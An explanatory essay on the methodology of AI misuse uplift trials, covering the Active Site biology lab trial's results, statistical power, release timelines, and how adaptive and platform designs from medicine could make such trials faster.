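# Adaptive and rolling designs for AI misuse uplift trials

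## What an uplift trial measures and why its answer comes late

An AI misuse uplift trial measures how much access to an AI model helps people do something dangerous. Researchers give some volunteers the model, withhold it from the rest, and set everyone the same harmless task, which stands in for a harmful one. The uplift is the difference in performance that access causes. AI developers and governments use the results to help judge whether a model is safe to release and which safeguards it needs. But a large trial takes months, and developers release new models while it runs, so the results tend to describe models that are no longer the best available.

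Evaluators usually test AI models without volunteers, by giving a model a fixed set of questions, called a benchmark, and marking its answers. For some years benchmarks helped rule out certain dangers, because the models did worse than experts. That changed in early 2025, when OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions from their own specialities, according to a co-author of the trial described below in a post for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Such a score doesn't show whether a beginner using the model could do the laboratory work, which has to be tested with people in a laboratory.

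The word "uplift" has no settled meaning. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 guidelines for such studies, lists conflicting uses. The research organisation RAND uses the word for any gain in human performance from AI, the UK's AI Safety Institute uses it for help to bad actors with harmful tasks, and OpenAI has used it for changes in a model's own performance between versions. For a misuse trial, the useful sense is causal: the change in human performance that AI causes, which can be zero or negative. *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) calls the term a misnomer because some "uplift" studies find no improvement.

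### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a research nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the largest trial of this kind in a physical biology laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, attended up to 39 four-hour sessions between 26 June and 22 August 2025. They attempted five tasks that together model making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The three "core" tasks were cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. The organisers used low-risk materials, stated the goal of each task, and left participants to work out the method.

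This trial had two arms, which are groups of participants who all get the same access. The 77 people in the AI arm could use the internet and the current models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that normally screen for dangerous requests switched off. The 76 people in the control arm had only the internet. Someone with bad intentions can already search the web, so the trial has to compare AI plus the internet with the internet alone to measure what AI adds.

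Keeping the control group from using AI is harder than keeping control patients in a drug trial from taking the drug, which they can rarely get elsewhere. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting AI safety tests, warns that control participants may turn to commercial AI tools after hours, and that search engines increasingly have AI built in. Active Site blocked AI tools, including the AI summaries on search pages, on the devices and the network. Four of the 76 control participants later admitted to occasionally using AI for study assistance, and leaving them out changed none of the conclusions.

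An independent statistician randomly assigned participants to the arms. If participants had chosen for themselves, the more motivated or able ones might have picked the AI, and nobody could have separated the model's effect from that of their motivation or ability. Random assignment leaves only chance differences between the arms, and statistical methods can estimate how large those are likely to be. The scientists who assessed the samples did not know which arm each sample came from. The participants knew whether they were using a chatbot, so some of any effect could come from what they expected AI to do for them.

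The endpoint is the outcome researchers choose in advance to judge a trial by. In this trial it was success at all three core tasks, because failure at any one would stop the whole process. Active Site registered this choice publicly before participants began, which prevented the team from later picking whichever measure gave the most interesting result.

AI made no detectable difference on that endpoint. Four of the 77 people in the AI arm completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 people who had only the internet (6.6%).

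| Outcome | AI plus internet | Internet only | Ratio of success rates (95% interval) | P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks (endpoint) | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) | 0.759 |
| Micropipetting (warm-up) | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) | 0.329 |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) | 0.059 |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) | 0.752 |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) | 0.192 |
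| RNA quantification | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) | 0.290 |

The P value is the probability of a result at least this favourable to the AI arm if AI in fact made no difference. The interval shows which ratios fit the data reasonably well. For the endpoint, it is so wide that AI might have cut the success rate to a quarter or multiplied it by two and a half. Active Site points out that with so few successes, one or two lucky participants can swing the result. Two more successes would have put the AI arm ahead, at 7.8%.

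Cell culture showed the strongest sign of a benefit. In the AI arm, 68.8% of participants succeeded, against 55.3% in the control arm, and they succeeded about six days sooner on average. The difference in success rates narrowly misses statistical significance at the usual 0.05 threshold. It is significant among the 128 participants who kept up their attendance (79.7% against 62.5%, P = 0.025), but that comparison deserves less weight because dropping people after randomisation can unbalance the arms, and the researchers tested several tasks without adjusting for the higher chance of a false positive.

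Because so few people finished the core tasks, Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that pools successes and failures across all five tasks. The model estimates that success on a "typical" task was 1.42 times the internet-only rate, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62, meaning that the true ratio has a 95% probability of lying in that range if the model's assumptions hold. For the core sequence itself, the estimate is 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. The team turned to this analysis after the registered one had proved uninformative, so it can only supplement the registered endpoint. The estimates are consistent with the team's finding that the AI arm was ahead at all but one of the procedural steps they monitored. A modest benefit is the most likely reading and a threefold effect is improbable, but the data are compatible with either a doubling or no effect.

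### False alarm and false reassurance

A trial like this can raise a false alarm, by concluding that a model gives dangerous uplift when it does not, or give false reassurance, by missing uplift that is real. Researchers limit false alarms by choosing in advance how small the P value must be before they declare an effect; Active Site chose 0.05. The risk of false reassurance depends on power, the chance that a trial detects an effect of a stated size if the effect is real. Active Site planned for 90% power, but success was much rarer than expected, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. Doubling the odds would raise the share of novices who succeed from the control arm's 6.6% to roughly 12%.

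Evaluators disagree about whether to guard more against false positives or false negatives. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a significance threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims, ten times stricter than Active Site's. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports an earlier trial in which 50 biology experts and 50 students planned answers to biological threat questions with or without GPT-4. Access raised accuracy by 0.88 points out of ten for the experts and 0.25 for the students, but neither gain was statistically significant. OpenAI's researchers observed that standard methods exist largely to prevent false positives, whereas in risk testing a false negative may do far more harm.

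By the usual normal approximation, a trial with 90% power at a one-sided threshold of 0.05 has about 64% power at the stricter threshold of 0.005, and it needs about 74% more participants to get back to 90%. OpenAI's argument seems better for a test meant to give warning, at least when a false alarm leads to a safeguard that the developer can later relax.

### How far the result reaches

Active Site tested one threat, a beginner working alone in a well-equipped laboratory. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up the laboratory, and they performed the tasks separately rather than as one continuous project. Not everyone in the AI arm used the models well. About 40% never uploaded an image, though the models could interpret photographs of their work. The trial also measured an average across participants, while a decision about misuse may depend on a few unusually capable or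 determined people.

The kind of task also matters a great deal. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices solving biology problems at a computer were 4.16 times as accurate with AI as with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). One explanation for the difference between kinds of task is tacit knowledge, the hands-on skill that people acquire only by practice and that a chatbot can hardly pass on in text.

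A later reanalysis makes that explanation look incomplete. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the Active Site participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. On the cloning task, the original figures suggested that 56 people in the AI arm had planned correctly, but only 12 of them succeeded at the bench. The notebooks showed that no more than 29 had taken a workable plan into the laboratory. Success at the hands-on stage could therefore have been as high as 41%, and much of the failure came earlier, during planning, which needs only a computer. The mid-2025 models often gave wrong advice at that step, and according to Rodriguez and colleagues, the models of 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes. If they are right, a repeat of the trial with newer models could find more uplift, and the 2025 result is a poor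 guide to the models now in use.

### More than a year for one answer

The laboratory sessions took eight weeks. The whole project, including task design and piloting, ethics approval and recruitment, took a team of four more than a year of dedicated work, according to the post for METR. It cost $1.9 million, between the post's figures of $0.4 million and $2.9 million for two well-known biology benchmarks. The post's author thinks skilled staff are scarcer than money. The paper is dated 18 February 2026, 180 days after the last session.

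Four new frontier models came out during the trial, and the organisers gave the AI arm access to new releases from the three chosen companies as they appeared. A developer typically has days or a few weeks between finishing a model's training and planning its deployment, so a trial on Active Site's timetable cannot inform the deployment decision.

Researchers also cannot simply rerun the trial on the next model, as they would a benchmark. One of the 16 practitioners whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed described reviewers asking why a study had not tried some other model, which would have required recruiting a new group of people. Another pointed out that even the same participants would perform differently six months later, because people everywhere are getting used to AI. This is drift, a change over time in how well participants would do regardless of which model is tested, and it makes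 it harder to compare an old trial with a new one.

Late answers still have some value. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 experts and practised forecasters to predict Active Site's result. The median forecast was 12% success with the internet and 27% with AI, far above the actual results. After learning the outcome, the group lowered its median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. When the forecasters imagined a repeat trial with a fivefold uplift, the estimate rose to 0.7%. These figures suggest that a bad result would change opinion more than the good one did, and developers most need to avoid a year's delay when the result is bad.

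The post for METR proposes in-depth trials about twice a year, to check the quicker benchmark tests that developers run on each model in between. A footnote suggests a "continuous" trial that recruits new participants as new models come out. The author expects each additional model to add little cost, since most of the expense is fixed. The post does not work out a design for such a trial, but medicine already has some that could be used.

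### Trials that change by rule

An adaptive design is a trial that may change in response to its own data, under rules written beforehand. *The Statistical Compass* (2026), a statistics text, treats the possible changes, their timing and the decision rules as parts of the design, which regulators, clinicians and patients can inspect before the study starts. A change that researchers improvise after seeing the results may alter what the final analysis means. The simplest adaptive design is the group-sequential trial, which includes one or more interim analyses, or planned looks at the data before the trial ends. Depending on the rules, researchers might then stop because the effect is already clear, stop because they have little hope of finding one, or carry on.

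A platform trial is a continuing trial that adds and drops arms under a fixed master protocol, with only a short appendix needed for each new arm. The arms are usually treatments in medicine, but would be models in an uplift trial. If Active Site had run a platform trial in 2025, it could have opened a new arm when OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August and randomly assigned new volunteers to that model or to the internet alone, while the first group kept using the June models.

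Formal stopping rules are standard in medical trials, but no published misuse uplift trial appears to have used them. Neither Hong and colleagues nor OpenAI describes an interim analysis. Unpublished trials may have used stopping rules. Of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with practitioners, three were unlikely ever to be published, for proprietary or security reasons.

Three design features could produce an answer sooner. A standing panel is a pool of screened novices and experts whom researchers can call on for successive rounds. It saves recruiting from scratch for each model, but returning participants bring what they learned in earlier rounds. A pre-registered protocol with interchangeable model arms lets researchers test a new model without designing a new study, though results from different rounds are harder to compare if the participants or the wider world have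 changed. Planned interim analyses let researchers end a trial as soon as the evidence is strong enough, but they reduce statistical power somewhat because the stopping rules must account for the added chance of a false positive with each extra look at the data.

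## Deciding which delay to remove

A standing panel, a reusable protocol and planned interim analyses each shorten a different stage of a trial. To choose among them, researchers need to know when someone will act on the result and which stage is delaying it.

### The deadline

The tightest deadline is the release of the model under test. Luca Righetti notes in the post for METR that developers plan to release a model within days or a few weeks of finishing its training.

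A looser deadline is the release of the next model, after which the result describes an old one. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes a "system card", a report on its safety testing, with each major model. The exact dates below come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview and the later cards for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Sonnet 5, Opus 5, and Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. The other dates are release months from Anthropic's Transparency Hub (2026). The list omits intermediate updates such as Opus 4.8.

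| Claude model | Date in 2026 | Position in Anthropic's range |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 7 April | Most capable so far; limited release |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 9 June | Fable 5 was the most capable model on general release |
| Sonnet 5 | 30 June | Below the frontier |
| Opus 5 | 24 July | No more capable overall than Fable 5 |
| Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | Advanced the frontier |
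| Opus 5.5 | September | Matched or beat Fable 5.1 on many tests |
| Sonnet 5.5 | September | Below Opus 5.5 on most tests |
| Haiku 5.5 | October | Below the frontier |

Eight releases in about six months are too many for a long trial on each, but a developer can reasonably skip human trials for models no more capable than one it already has. Half of the eight were in that group, including Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic put through automated tests only. The gaps between releases that were more capable than Anthropic's existing models were nine weeks (April to June) and twelve weeks (June to September), although Opus 5.5 then followed within the month.

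Twelve weeks is long enough for Active Site's laboratory sessions but not for the rest of its project. A team that started identical sessions on 9 June 2026, the day of the Fable 5 card, would have finished them in early August, about four weeks before Fable 5.1. If the team had then taken as long as Active Site to publish, its paper would have appeared around the start of February 2027.

A developer can also gain time by starting the trial before training ends. Anthropic ran its uplift trials for Mythos Preview on an earlier snapshot, a version of the model saved during training, because trials take longer than automated tests. It then used automated tests to check whether the snapshot and the finished model had similar capabilities in the relevant areas. This is sensible, but the trial then depends on the automated tests it was meant to supplement. Anthropic acknowledges that Mythos Preview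 reached the ceiling of many of its most objective tests, and a test on which both versions score near the maximum can't show that one is better.

### Where the time goes

Researchers rarely report how long each stage of an uplift trial took, but the available figures suggest that preparation takes longer than participation. Active Site's sessions took eight weeks of a project that lasted over a year. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, in which ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a routine bacterial procedure. The procedure took about three days, but the researchers warn that such studies can take months to plan and run.

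The next table divides a laboratory trial into six stages. All the durations except the eight weeks of participation are assumptions, chosen to show how the savings compare.

| Stage | First trial (weeks) | Repeat with a new model (weeks) | What shortens it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task design and piloting | 16 | 1 | Reusable protocol |
| Ethics approval | 6 | 1 | Reusable protocol |
| Recruitment and screening | 6 | 1 | Standing panel |
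| Participation | 8 | 8 | Interim analyses, sometimes |
| Grading | 2 | 2 | Tasks that are quick to mark |
| Analysis | 4 | 2 | Analysis code written in advance |
| Total | 42 | 15 | |

On these assumptions, the reusable protocol saves 20 weeks and the panel saves five. An interim analysis that ended the trial halfway through participation would save at most four. The protocol and the panel save no time in the first round, because someone has to build them first, so they suit a team that expects to run several rounds.

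Design takes so long partly because the task has to be hard enough that few people manage it without AI, yet still resemble what a real attacker would do. Romero-Severson and colleagues think that finding an ideal task would require an "immense investment" in testing candidate tasks on volunteers. They recommend picking a task that fits the threat and making it harder, for example with a time limit. Practitioners interviewed for *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the revised version of the interview study, suggested that organisations share libraries of tasks. One practitioner proposed using AI agents as stand-in participants in pilots, which could expose a badly designed task before any volunteer arrives.

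A reusable protocol is less certain to save time on ethics approval. The Los Alamos team needed its review board's approval before enrolling anyone. A reusable protocol helps only if the board will approve the core document once and treat each new model as a small amendment, but a board may well want a fuller review when the new model is much more capable.

None of the three devices makes grading faster. A computer can mark a multiple-choice answer at once, whereas Anthropic had several outside experts assess each plan in one of its trials. The team can speed up analysis by separating the registered result from everything else it wants to learn. For example, Righetti mentions searching hundreds of pages for places where a model gave bad advice, which is valuable but doesn't have to delay the main comparison.

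### When an interim analysis saves no time

Researchers can stop a trial early only if some outcomes arrive well before others. Suppose they enrol participants evenly over *E* weeks and learn each person's outcome *T* weeks after that person starts. The full trial then lasts *E* + *T* weeks. Half the outcomes are known after *E*/2 + *T* weeks, so stopping at that point saves *E*/2 weeks, minus the time needed to grade and analyse the interim data.

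| Trial | Enrolment, *E* | Time to outcome, *T* | Halfway look | Full trial | Most it can save |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, everyone starts together | 0 weeks | 8 weeks | Week 8 | Week 8 | None |
| Laboratory, staggered starts | 8 weeks | 8 weeks | Week 12 | Week 16 | 4 weeks |
| Computer task, staggered starts | 8 weeks | 1 week | Week 5 | Week 9 | 4 weeks |

If everyone starts on the same day and the outcomes arrive at the end, the trial is over before any result could stop it early. Staggering the starts makes early stopping possible, but it also delays the answer. In the table, the staggered laboratory trial that stops early still finishes four weeks after the one in which everyone starts together. If speed is the aim, a team with room for all its participants should therefore run them at once and skip the interim look.

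Interim analyses save time when the team must run participants in staggered groups. A trial that needs 160 participants in a laboratory with 40 places would have to run four groups in succession. At eight weeks each, the groups would take 32 weeks, but a clear result after the second could end the trial at week 16.

An interim look is also useful only if the outcome is common enough. Only nine of Active Site's 153 participants completed all three core tasks. Even if the team had staggered the starts, a halfway look would have included four or five successes, too few to detect a difference between the arms unless AI's effect was enormous.

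One remedy is to divide the task into independent segments, as Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend, so that someone who fails one can still attempt the next. They wanted to locate the point of failure, but segments also yield outcomes sooner. In their pilot, all five people with AI and four of the five without it passed the first day's stage, but only three people with AI and one without it completed the whole procedure on their first attempt. The groups were small and experts gave some help, so these figures are weak evidence about uplift. They do show that an early segment can mislead, since the gap between the groups appeared later.

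### What short tasks can replace

Researchers can measure every outcome sooner if they set a shorter task. The novice study by Zhang and colleagues, a collaboration led by the AI data company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, shortened its tasks by keeping all the work on a computer. Time limits ranged from 1.5 hours for a question on laboratory troubleshooting to 13 hours for a multi-part design exercise. Every 30 minutes, participants recorded their best answer so far and their confidence in it.

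AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, a factor of roughly three and a half. The headline figure of 4.16 is higher because it is an odds ratio. On a set of virology questions, the average score was 0.277 with AI and 0.051 without. The models working alone often did better than the novices using them, which suggests that more skilful users would have shown a larger uplift.

The study took the team months, though each participant worked for only a small part of that time. Ten people without a science background answered most of the questions over two months, while 47 others with scientific and programming experience typically did one longer task each. The time limits for the ten people's questions add up to about 816 hours, or 82 hours each. Working full time, they could have finished in little more than two weeks, and a larger panel could have finished sooner. Adding participants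 can't shorten a laboratory procedure in the same way, because it doesn't make cells grow faster.

The result is less certain than the size of the effect suggests. The ten participants alternated between working with and without AI in a fixed order instead of being randomly assigned, and some of the 57 had experience in testing or prompting language models. The available models changed even during this study, because the researchers added Claude Opus 4 when it came out halfway through. Only 11% of participants used it, and the researchers found no significant effect on the results.

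Interim analyses based on half-hourly answers would tend to understate the uplift. On most question sets, scores improved over time for people with AI but hardly changed for people without it. According to Scale AI's summary of the study, the advantage often grew with time. An interim analysis should therefore count finished tasks, and use the earlier answers only to study how the gap develops.

Short tasks leave out the physical work and the weeks of failed attempts and repairs that come with it. Zhang and colleagues call it an urgent open question whether their findings transfer to a real laboratory. In the Los Alamos team's early sessions, a version of ChatGPT that worked with video and speech kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that didn't have one. A computer-based task would have hidden this problem. Graders who didn't know the machine might have given good marks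 to a written plan containing that instruction.

A short task may also include material that participants would otherwise have to find. For the 13-hour exercise, the researchers gave everyone the key scientific paper, and the advantage of AI disappeared (0.534 with AI, 0.582 without). They suspect that providing the paper removed the search in which AI would have helped most.

Even so, short tasks can test the planning stage. Much of the failure in Active Site's cloning task happened at that stage, according to a later reanalysis by Rodriguez and colleagues. Anthropic's virology trial for Mythos Preview tested planning with experts instead of novices. Biologists with doctoral-level training had 16 working hours, within three days, to write a complete laboratory protocol. The 12 people using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical errors out of a possible 18, compared with 6.6 for the ten using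 the older Opus 4.6. Anthropic also reports that the Mythos Preview group did significantly better than a control group of six people with only the internet.

That timetable comes close to fitting a release decision, but the arms were very small. Comparing 12 people with six gives 80% power only if the true difference is at least roughly 1.4 standard deviations. A trial of this size can confirm a very large uplift but can easily miss a moderate one. Anthropic also stresses that there is a significant gap between having even a perfect written protocol and carrying it out.

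### How often to run a trial

Righetti proposes running trials twice a year, each covering several models, and running them more often over time. His proposal requires that releases be meaningfully reversible. If a trial finds that a model available only through its developer's own service needs stronger safeguards, the developer can still add them, and a few months of higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. He says the proposal fails when a release cannot be rolled back, the stakes between trials are too high, or the next trial is too far away.

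The "continuous" trial in his footnote is a contingency plan, meant for a period when decision-makers need constant evidence.

SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* forecasts that researchers might repeat laboratory trials annually for now, but not for every release or even every generation of models. The essay describes a "cost cliff" between benchmarks, which cost tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars to develop, and well-powered trials, which cost millions. It also warns that a slightly wrong choice of participants, task or duration can produce a false negative, which is a reason not to rush the design.

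The two views differ mainly on how much it costs to add another model to a trial. Righetti expects it to cost little, which is true if the new model joins a set that the AI arm already uses, as happened in Active Site's trial. But the trial then measures the effect of the whole set, so researchers can't tell how much the new model contributed. Measuring that requires a separate arm, and Active Site's trial lacked statistical power even with about 77 people in each arm. Fixed costs fall with repetition, as Righetti expects, but researchers must still pay to find and supervise more novices.

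Running two trials a year instead of one would keep the evidence considerably more current. Suppose a trial takes three months from its first session to its result, and tests the newest models available at the start. With two trials a year, decision-makers would rely on evidence about models that were three to nine months old. With one, the models would be three to fifteen months old. Even in nine months, Anthropic would release several frontier models at its 2026 pace.

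Paskov and colleagues describe a general tension between speed and rigour. They approached 53 people and, in July and August 2025, interviewed 16 about studies with a median of 110 participants. Seven of the 16 studies concerned worst-case misuse. They conclude that rigorous studies of long tasks may take months or years from design to completion, during which both the model and the question can change. One interviewee, preparing a cybersecurity study, noticed that a model refused more requests after an update and that the earlier version was no longer available.

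A faster trial can also be more rigorous, because the product being tested is less likely to change over days than over months. A change that reaches all participants at once can leave the comparison between arms sound, but the result then describes a changing product instead of one model. The interviewees proposed nine kinds of remedy, including fixed snapshots but not platform trials or interim analyses. The case for those two therefore has to rest on experience in medicine and on calculations like those above. Only one interviewee worked for an AI company, so the study also provides little evidence about the deadlines developers face internally.

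### Matching the design to the deadline

Whether an interim analysis can help depends on how soon each outcome arrives and whether all the participants can start together. The table below combines these two factors with the deadline. Its last row covers cases such as publishing a model's weights (the numbers that define it), where the developer can't recall copies that other people have downloaded.

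| Deadline | Time to outcome | Supply of participants | Suitable design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release in days or a few weeks | Hours to days | Screened panel, available at once | Short computer-based trial on a late snapshot, with protocol and approval already in place; no interim analysis |
| Next frontier model in two or three months | Hours to days | People join week by week | Rolling trial with interim analyses |
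| Next frontier model in two or three months | Several weeks | Panel and laboratory space for everyone | Single-group laboratory trial under a reusable protocol; no interim analysis |
| Review of safeguards every six to twelve months | Several weeks | Small groups in succession | Platform trial with interim analyses between groups |
| Release that cannot be reversed | Any | Any | Trial completed before release, with the release date moved if necessary |

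## Writing a protocol that lets model arms be swapped

A reusable protocol saves time only if the team separates the parts of the trial that stay the same from the parts that change with the model. Medical platform trials do this with a master protocol and its appendices. Nobody appears to have published a master protocol for a misuse uplift trial, so evaluators would have to adapt the medical format.

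### How three medical trials changed their arms

RECOVERY tested treatments for people in hospital with COVID-19, mainly in Britain. *Experiences of the Data Monitoring Committee for the RECOVERY trial* (Sandercock, Darbyshire and colleagues, 2022) reports that the trial's investigators began drafting the protocol on 9 March 2020 and randomised the first patient ten days later. Over two years they tested 14 treatments in adults and enrolled more than 45,000 patients. They closed an arm when it reached its planned size, or when an independent committee that could see the results advised them that the answer was clear. The arm testing the steroid dexamethasone reached its planned 2,000 patients on 8 June. Eight days later the investigators announced that the drug cut deaths by about a third among patients on ventilators.

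In RECOVERY, each patient could be assigned to at most one of the first four treatments. From April 2020 the investigators added most new treatments so that one patient could help test several. REMAP-CAP, an international trial of treatments for severe pneumonia, uses this arrangement throughout. According to the trial report *Tocilizumab, sarilumab and anakinra in critically ill patients with COVID-19*, its investigators group treatments into "domains", and a patient can join several domains but receives only one option in each. They add a domain to test a new question, and close an option when the estimated probability that it works, or that it doesn't, passes a preset level. *The Rise of Adaptive Platform Trials in Critical Care* reports that the trial has enrolled more than 13,000 patients since 2016 and published results from nine domains. Nearly half of the patients joined more than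 one domain.

I-SPY 2, a breast cancer trial, ran from 2010 to 2022. *Adaptive Bayesian Clinical Trials*, by the trial's designer, Berry (2025), gives three reasons for closing an arm: strong results, poor prospects, or reaching a maximum number of patients. Strong results meant at least an 85% predicted chance of success in a later 300-patient trial, according to *Neoadjuvant T-DM1/pertuzumab and paclitaxel/trastuzumab/pertuzumab for HER2+ breast cancer*. Nine of the 23 experimental therapies met that standard, and four of those nine have since received marketing approval.

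I-SPY 2 also assigned more new patients to the treatments that were doing best, so that more of them would benefit. An uplift trial has no such reason to favour an arm, because participants' health doesn't depend on which model they use. Fixed allocation is easier to run and analyse.

A platform trial does not always save money. Thorlund, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Logistical Challenges in Platform Randomized Trials*, cite an estimate that well-used platforms cost 17% to 57% less than separate trials, but they think its assumptions rarely hold in practice. In FLAIR, a leukaemia trial, each new arm brought more computing, ethics and document work. Researchers registered more than 59 platform trials during the COVID-19 pandemic, but only a handful ever added a treatment. A team that expects to test only one or two models should probably write an ordinary protocol.

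### The fixed core

The review *Platform trials* says that rules in the master protocol apply to every participant, while rules in an appendix apply only to its own comparison. The master protocol must also state that researchers may add and remove arms. *Primer for clinical researchers on innovative trial designs for emergency medicine* says that the core protocol and its statistical plan should ideally never change.

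For an uplift trial, the core would cover the six subjects below. Active Site ran a single trial with no plan for later rounds, but Hong and colleagues describe its choices in enough detail to show what each entry might contain.

| Part of the core | What it settles | Active Site's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Who may take part | Adults with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques |
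| Tasks | Instructions, materials and time | Five tasks with goals but no methods, over 39 sessions |
| Endpoint | What counts as success | Success at all three core tasks |
| Grading | Who marks the work and what they know | Couriers collected samples, and assessors received them in batches that mixed the two arms |
| Analysis | The test, the threshold and how to treat dropouts | One-sided test at 0.05, with everyone randomised included |
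| Control | What people without the model may use | The internet, with AI tools, email and messaging blocked and forums read-only |

The control entry should be a rule, such as "block every AI tool known at the start of the round", because a list of banned websites would soon be out of date.

A team shouldn't fix the protocol's core before it has tried the task on enough people. Active Site expected, partly from pilot work, that 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the AI arm would complete the core tasks, but far fewer did. If a second round kept the same endpoint and 6.6% of the control group again succeeded, it would need about 315 people in each arm for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, by the usual normal approximation. That is four times as many as Active Site had.

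Thorlund and colleagues recommend starting with a conventional trial and building its systems so that it can grow into a platform later. This seems right for uplift trials, since the team would discover a bad endpoint in the first trial, before committing several rounds to it. *A perioperative medicine platform trial (PROMPT)* describes a new platform trial in surgery that also starts small. It has a full master protocol but studies only oxygen levels at first, and its investigators plan to add blood sugar control and transfusion later.

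### The appendix for each model

The appendix defines what people in one arm receive. Published reports often leave this vague. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that developers' reports can leave it unclear whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice exam or planned a project. The core would answer those questions, and one page per arm can cover the rest:

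- The snapshot, with its exact version identifier and the date until which the developer guarantees it.
- The safeguards, meaning which filters are on and whether the developer has also trained the model itself to refuse dangerous requests. Turning off a filter leaves that training in place.
- The tools, such as web search, image upload and the ability to run code.
- The system prompt, which is the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message.
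- The usage limits, including the number of messages and the hours of access.
- Any participant training that is specific to the model.
- The records that the team can export.

Active Site shows why the last item is needed. Its count of participants who uploaded images covers only OpenAI's and Google's models, because the team could not export files from the Claude data.

Usage limits may matter less than they seem to. People in Active Site's AI arm sent an average of 23 prompts a day and exchanged anywhere from almost no text to 1.4 million tokens (word fragments) with the models. Heavier users were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a substantial benefit. An appendix should still state any usage limit, because a later model with a stricter limit could look less helpful than it is.

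General training belongs in the core of the protocol. Active Site gave everyone a four-hour course on using chatbots before randomising them, so both arms started with similar preparation. The course contained no material about any one company's product. If a team trained only the people who received a particular model, the trial would measure the combined effect of the model and the training.

That combined effect is sometimes worth knowing. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees distinguished how well people use AI today from how well they might use a model a few years after its release. A trial could study both by borrowing REMAP-CAP's domains, assigning each participant a model in one domain and basic or extended training in the other. Each participant would then provide evidence about both the model and the training. The trial would need many more people, however, to show that training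 changes the uplift from a particular model.

Participants also need to know what they are agreeing to. *Practical guidance for conducting high-quality and rapid interim analyses* (Mossop, Walmsley and colleagues, 2025) suggests a master information sheet and a shorter sheet for each arm, which the team can submit for approval at the outset. Evaluators can't describe a model that doesn't exist yet, but they could ask the ethics board to approve a template with blanks for the developer's name and the data the developer will receive. The board could require a full review for any arm that changes the tasks or materials.

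### One fixed model or the best available

An appendix can specify that participants get access to one fixed model snapshot or to whichever models are best at the time. A fixed snapshot suits a developer deciding what safeguards a particular model needs, and it allows comparisons between models. If a government wants to know how much help a novice could get this year, the best available models are a better fit, since a real attacker would also switch to a better model when one appeared.

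Active Site in effect chose the best-available arm, because it defined access by company instead of by model and let participants switch freely. OpenAI's models produced 41.7% of the text, Google's 32.6% and Anthropic's 25.7%. The organisers added GPT-5 at session 28 of 39, on 7 August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.1 at session 35, on 18 August. A participant could therefore use GPT-5 in at most 12 sessions and Opus 4.1 in at most five.

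The trial estimated the effect of offering novices a changing selection of models from three companies over eight weeks in summer 2025. We can learn very little about GPT-5 from its result. Suppose that GPT-5 would have raised the success rate by 20 percentage points if participants had used it from the first day, that the older models added nothing, and that the benefit was proportional to the number of sessions with GPT-5. The trial would then have shown a gain of about six points. Detecting a six-point gain takes roughly ten times as many participants as detecting a 20-point gain.

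The comparison stayed fair because everyone in the AI arm got the new models on the same day. But nobody can repeat the trial with the same sequence of releases. For most rolling trials, the best compromise is to freeze the models during each round and update them between rounds.

### Keeping the model the same

An AI developer can change a model for every user overnight, even during a trial. Paskov and colleagues identify nine challenges, and this is the only one they class as specific to language models, with little or no precedent in other trials. A developer may change the system prompt, a safety filter or a connected tool without announcing it. Such changes can make the model refuse more often, as the interviewee preparing a cybersecurity study found. If a change reaches some participants before others, people in the same arm are using different products, and the comparison may be biased.

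The practitioners want developers to guarantee a fixed version for the length of a study and to provide identifiers for the model and its settings. For sensitive models, developers could give researchers access through a secure environment. Filters usually run outside the model, so the guarantee has to cover the whole system. Otherwise, a developer could keep the snapshot unchanged and still cause more refusals by tightening the filter.

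The team can check the guarantee by sending the model the same set of task-related requests every week and counting the refusals. With about 140 requests in each batch, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the refusal rate from 5% to 15% at the usual 0.05 significance threshold. The check could miss a change that makes the model's advice worse without making it refuse more often. If a developer publishes a model's weights, researchers can largely avoid the problem by running their own copy.

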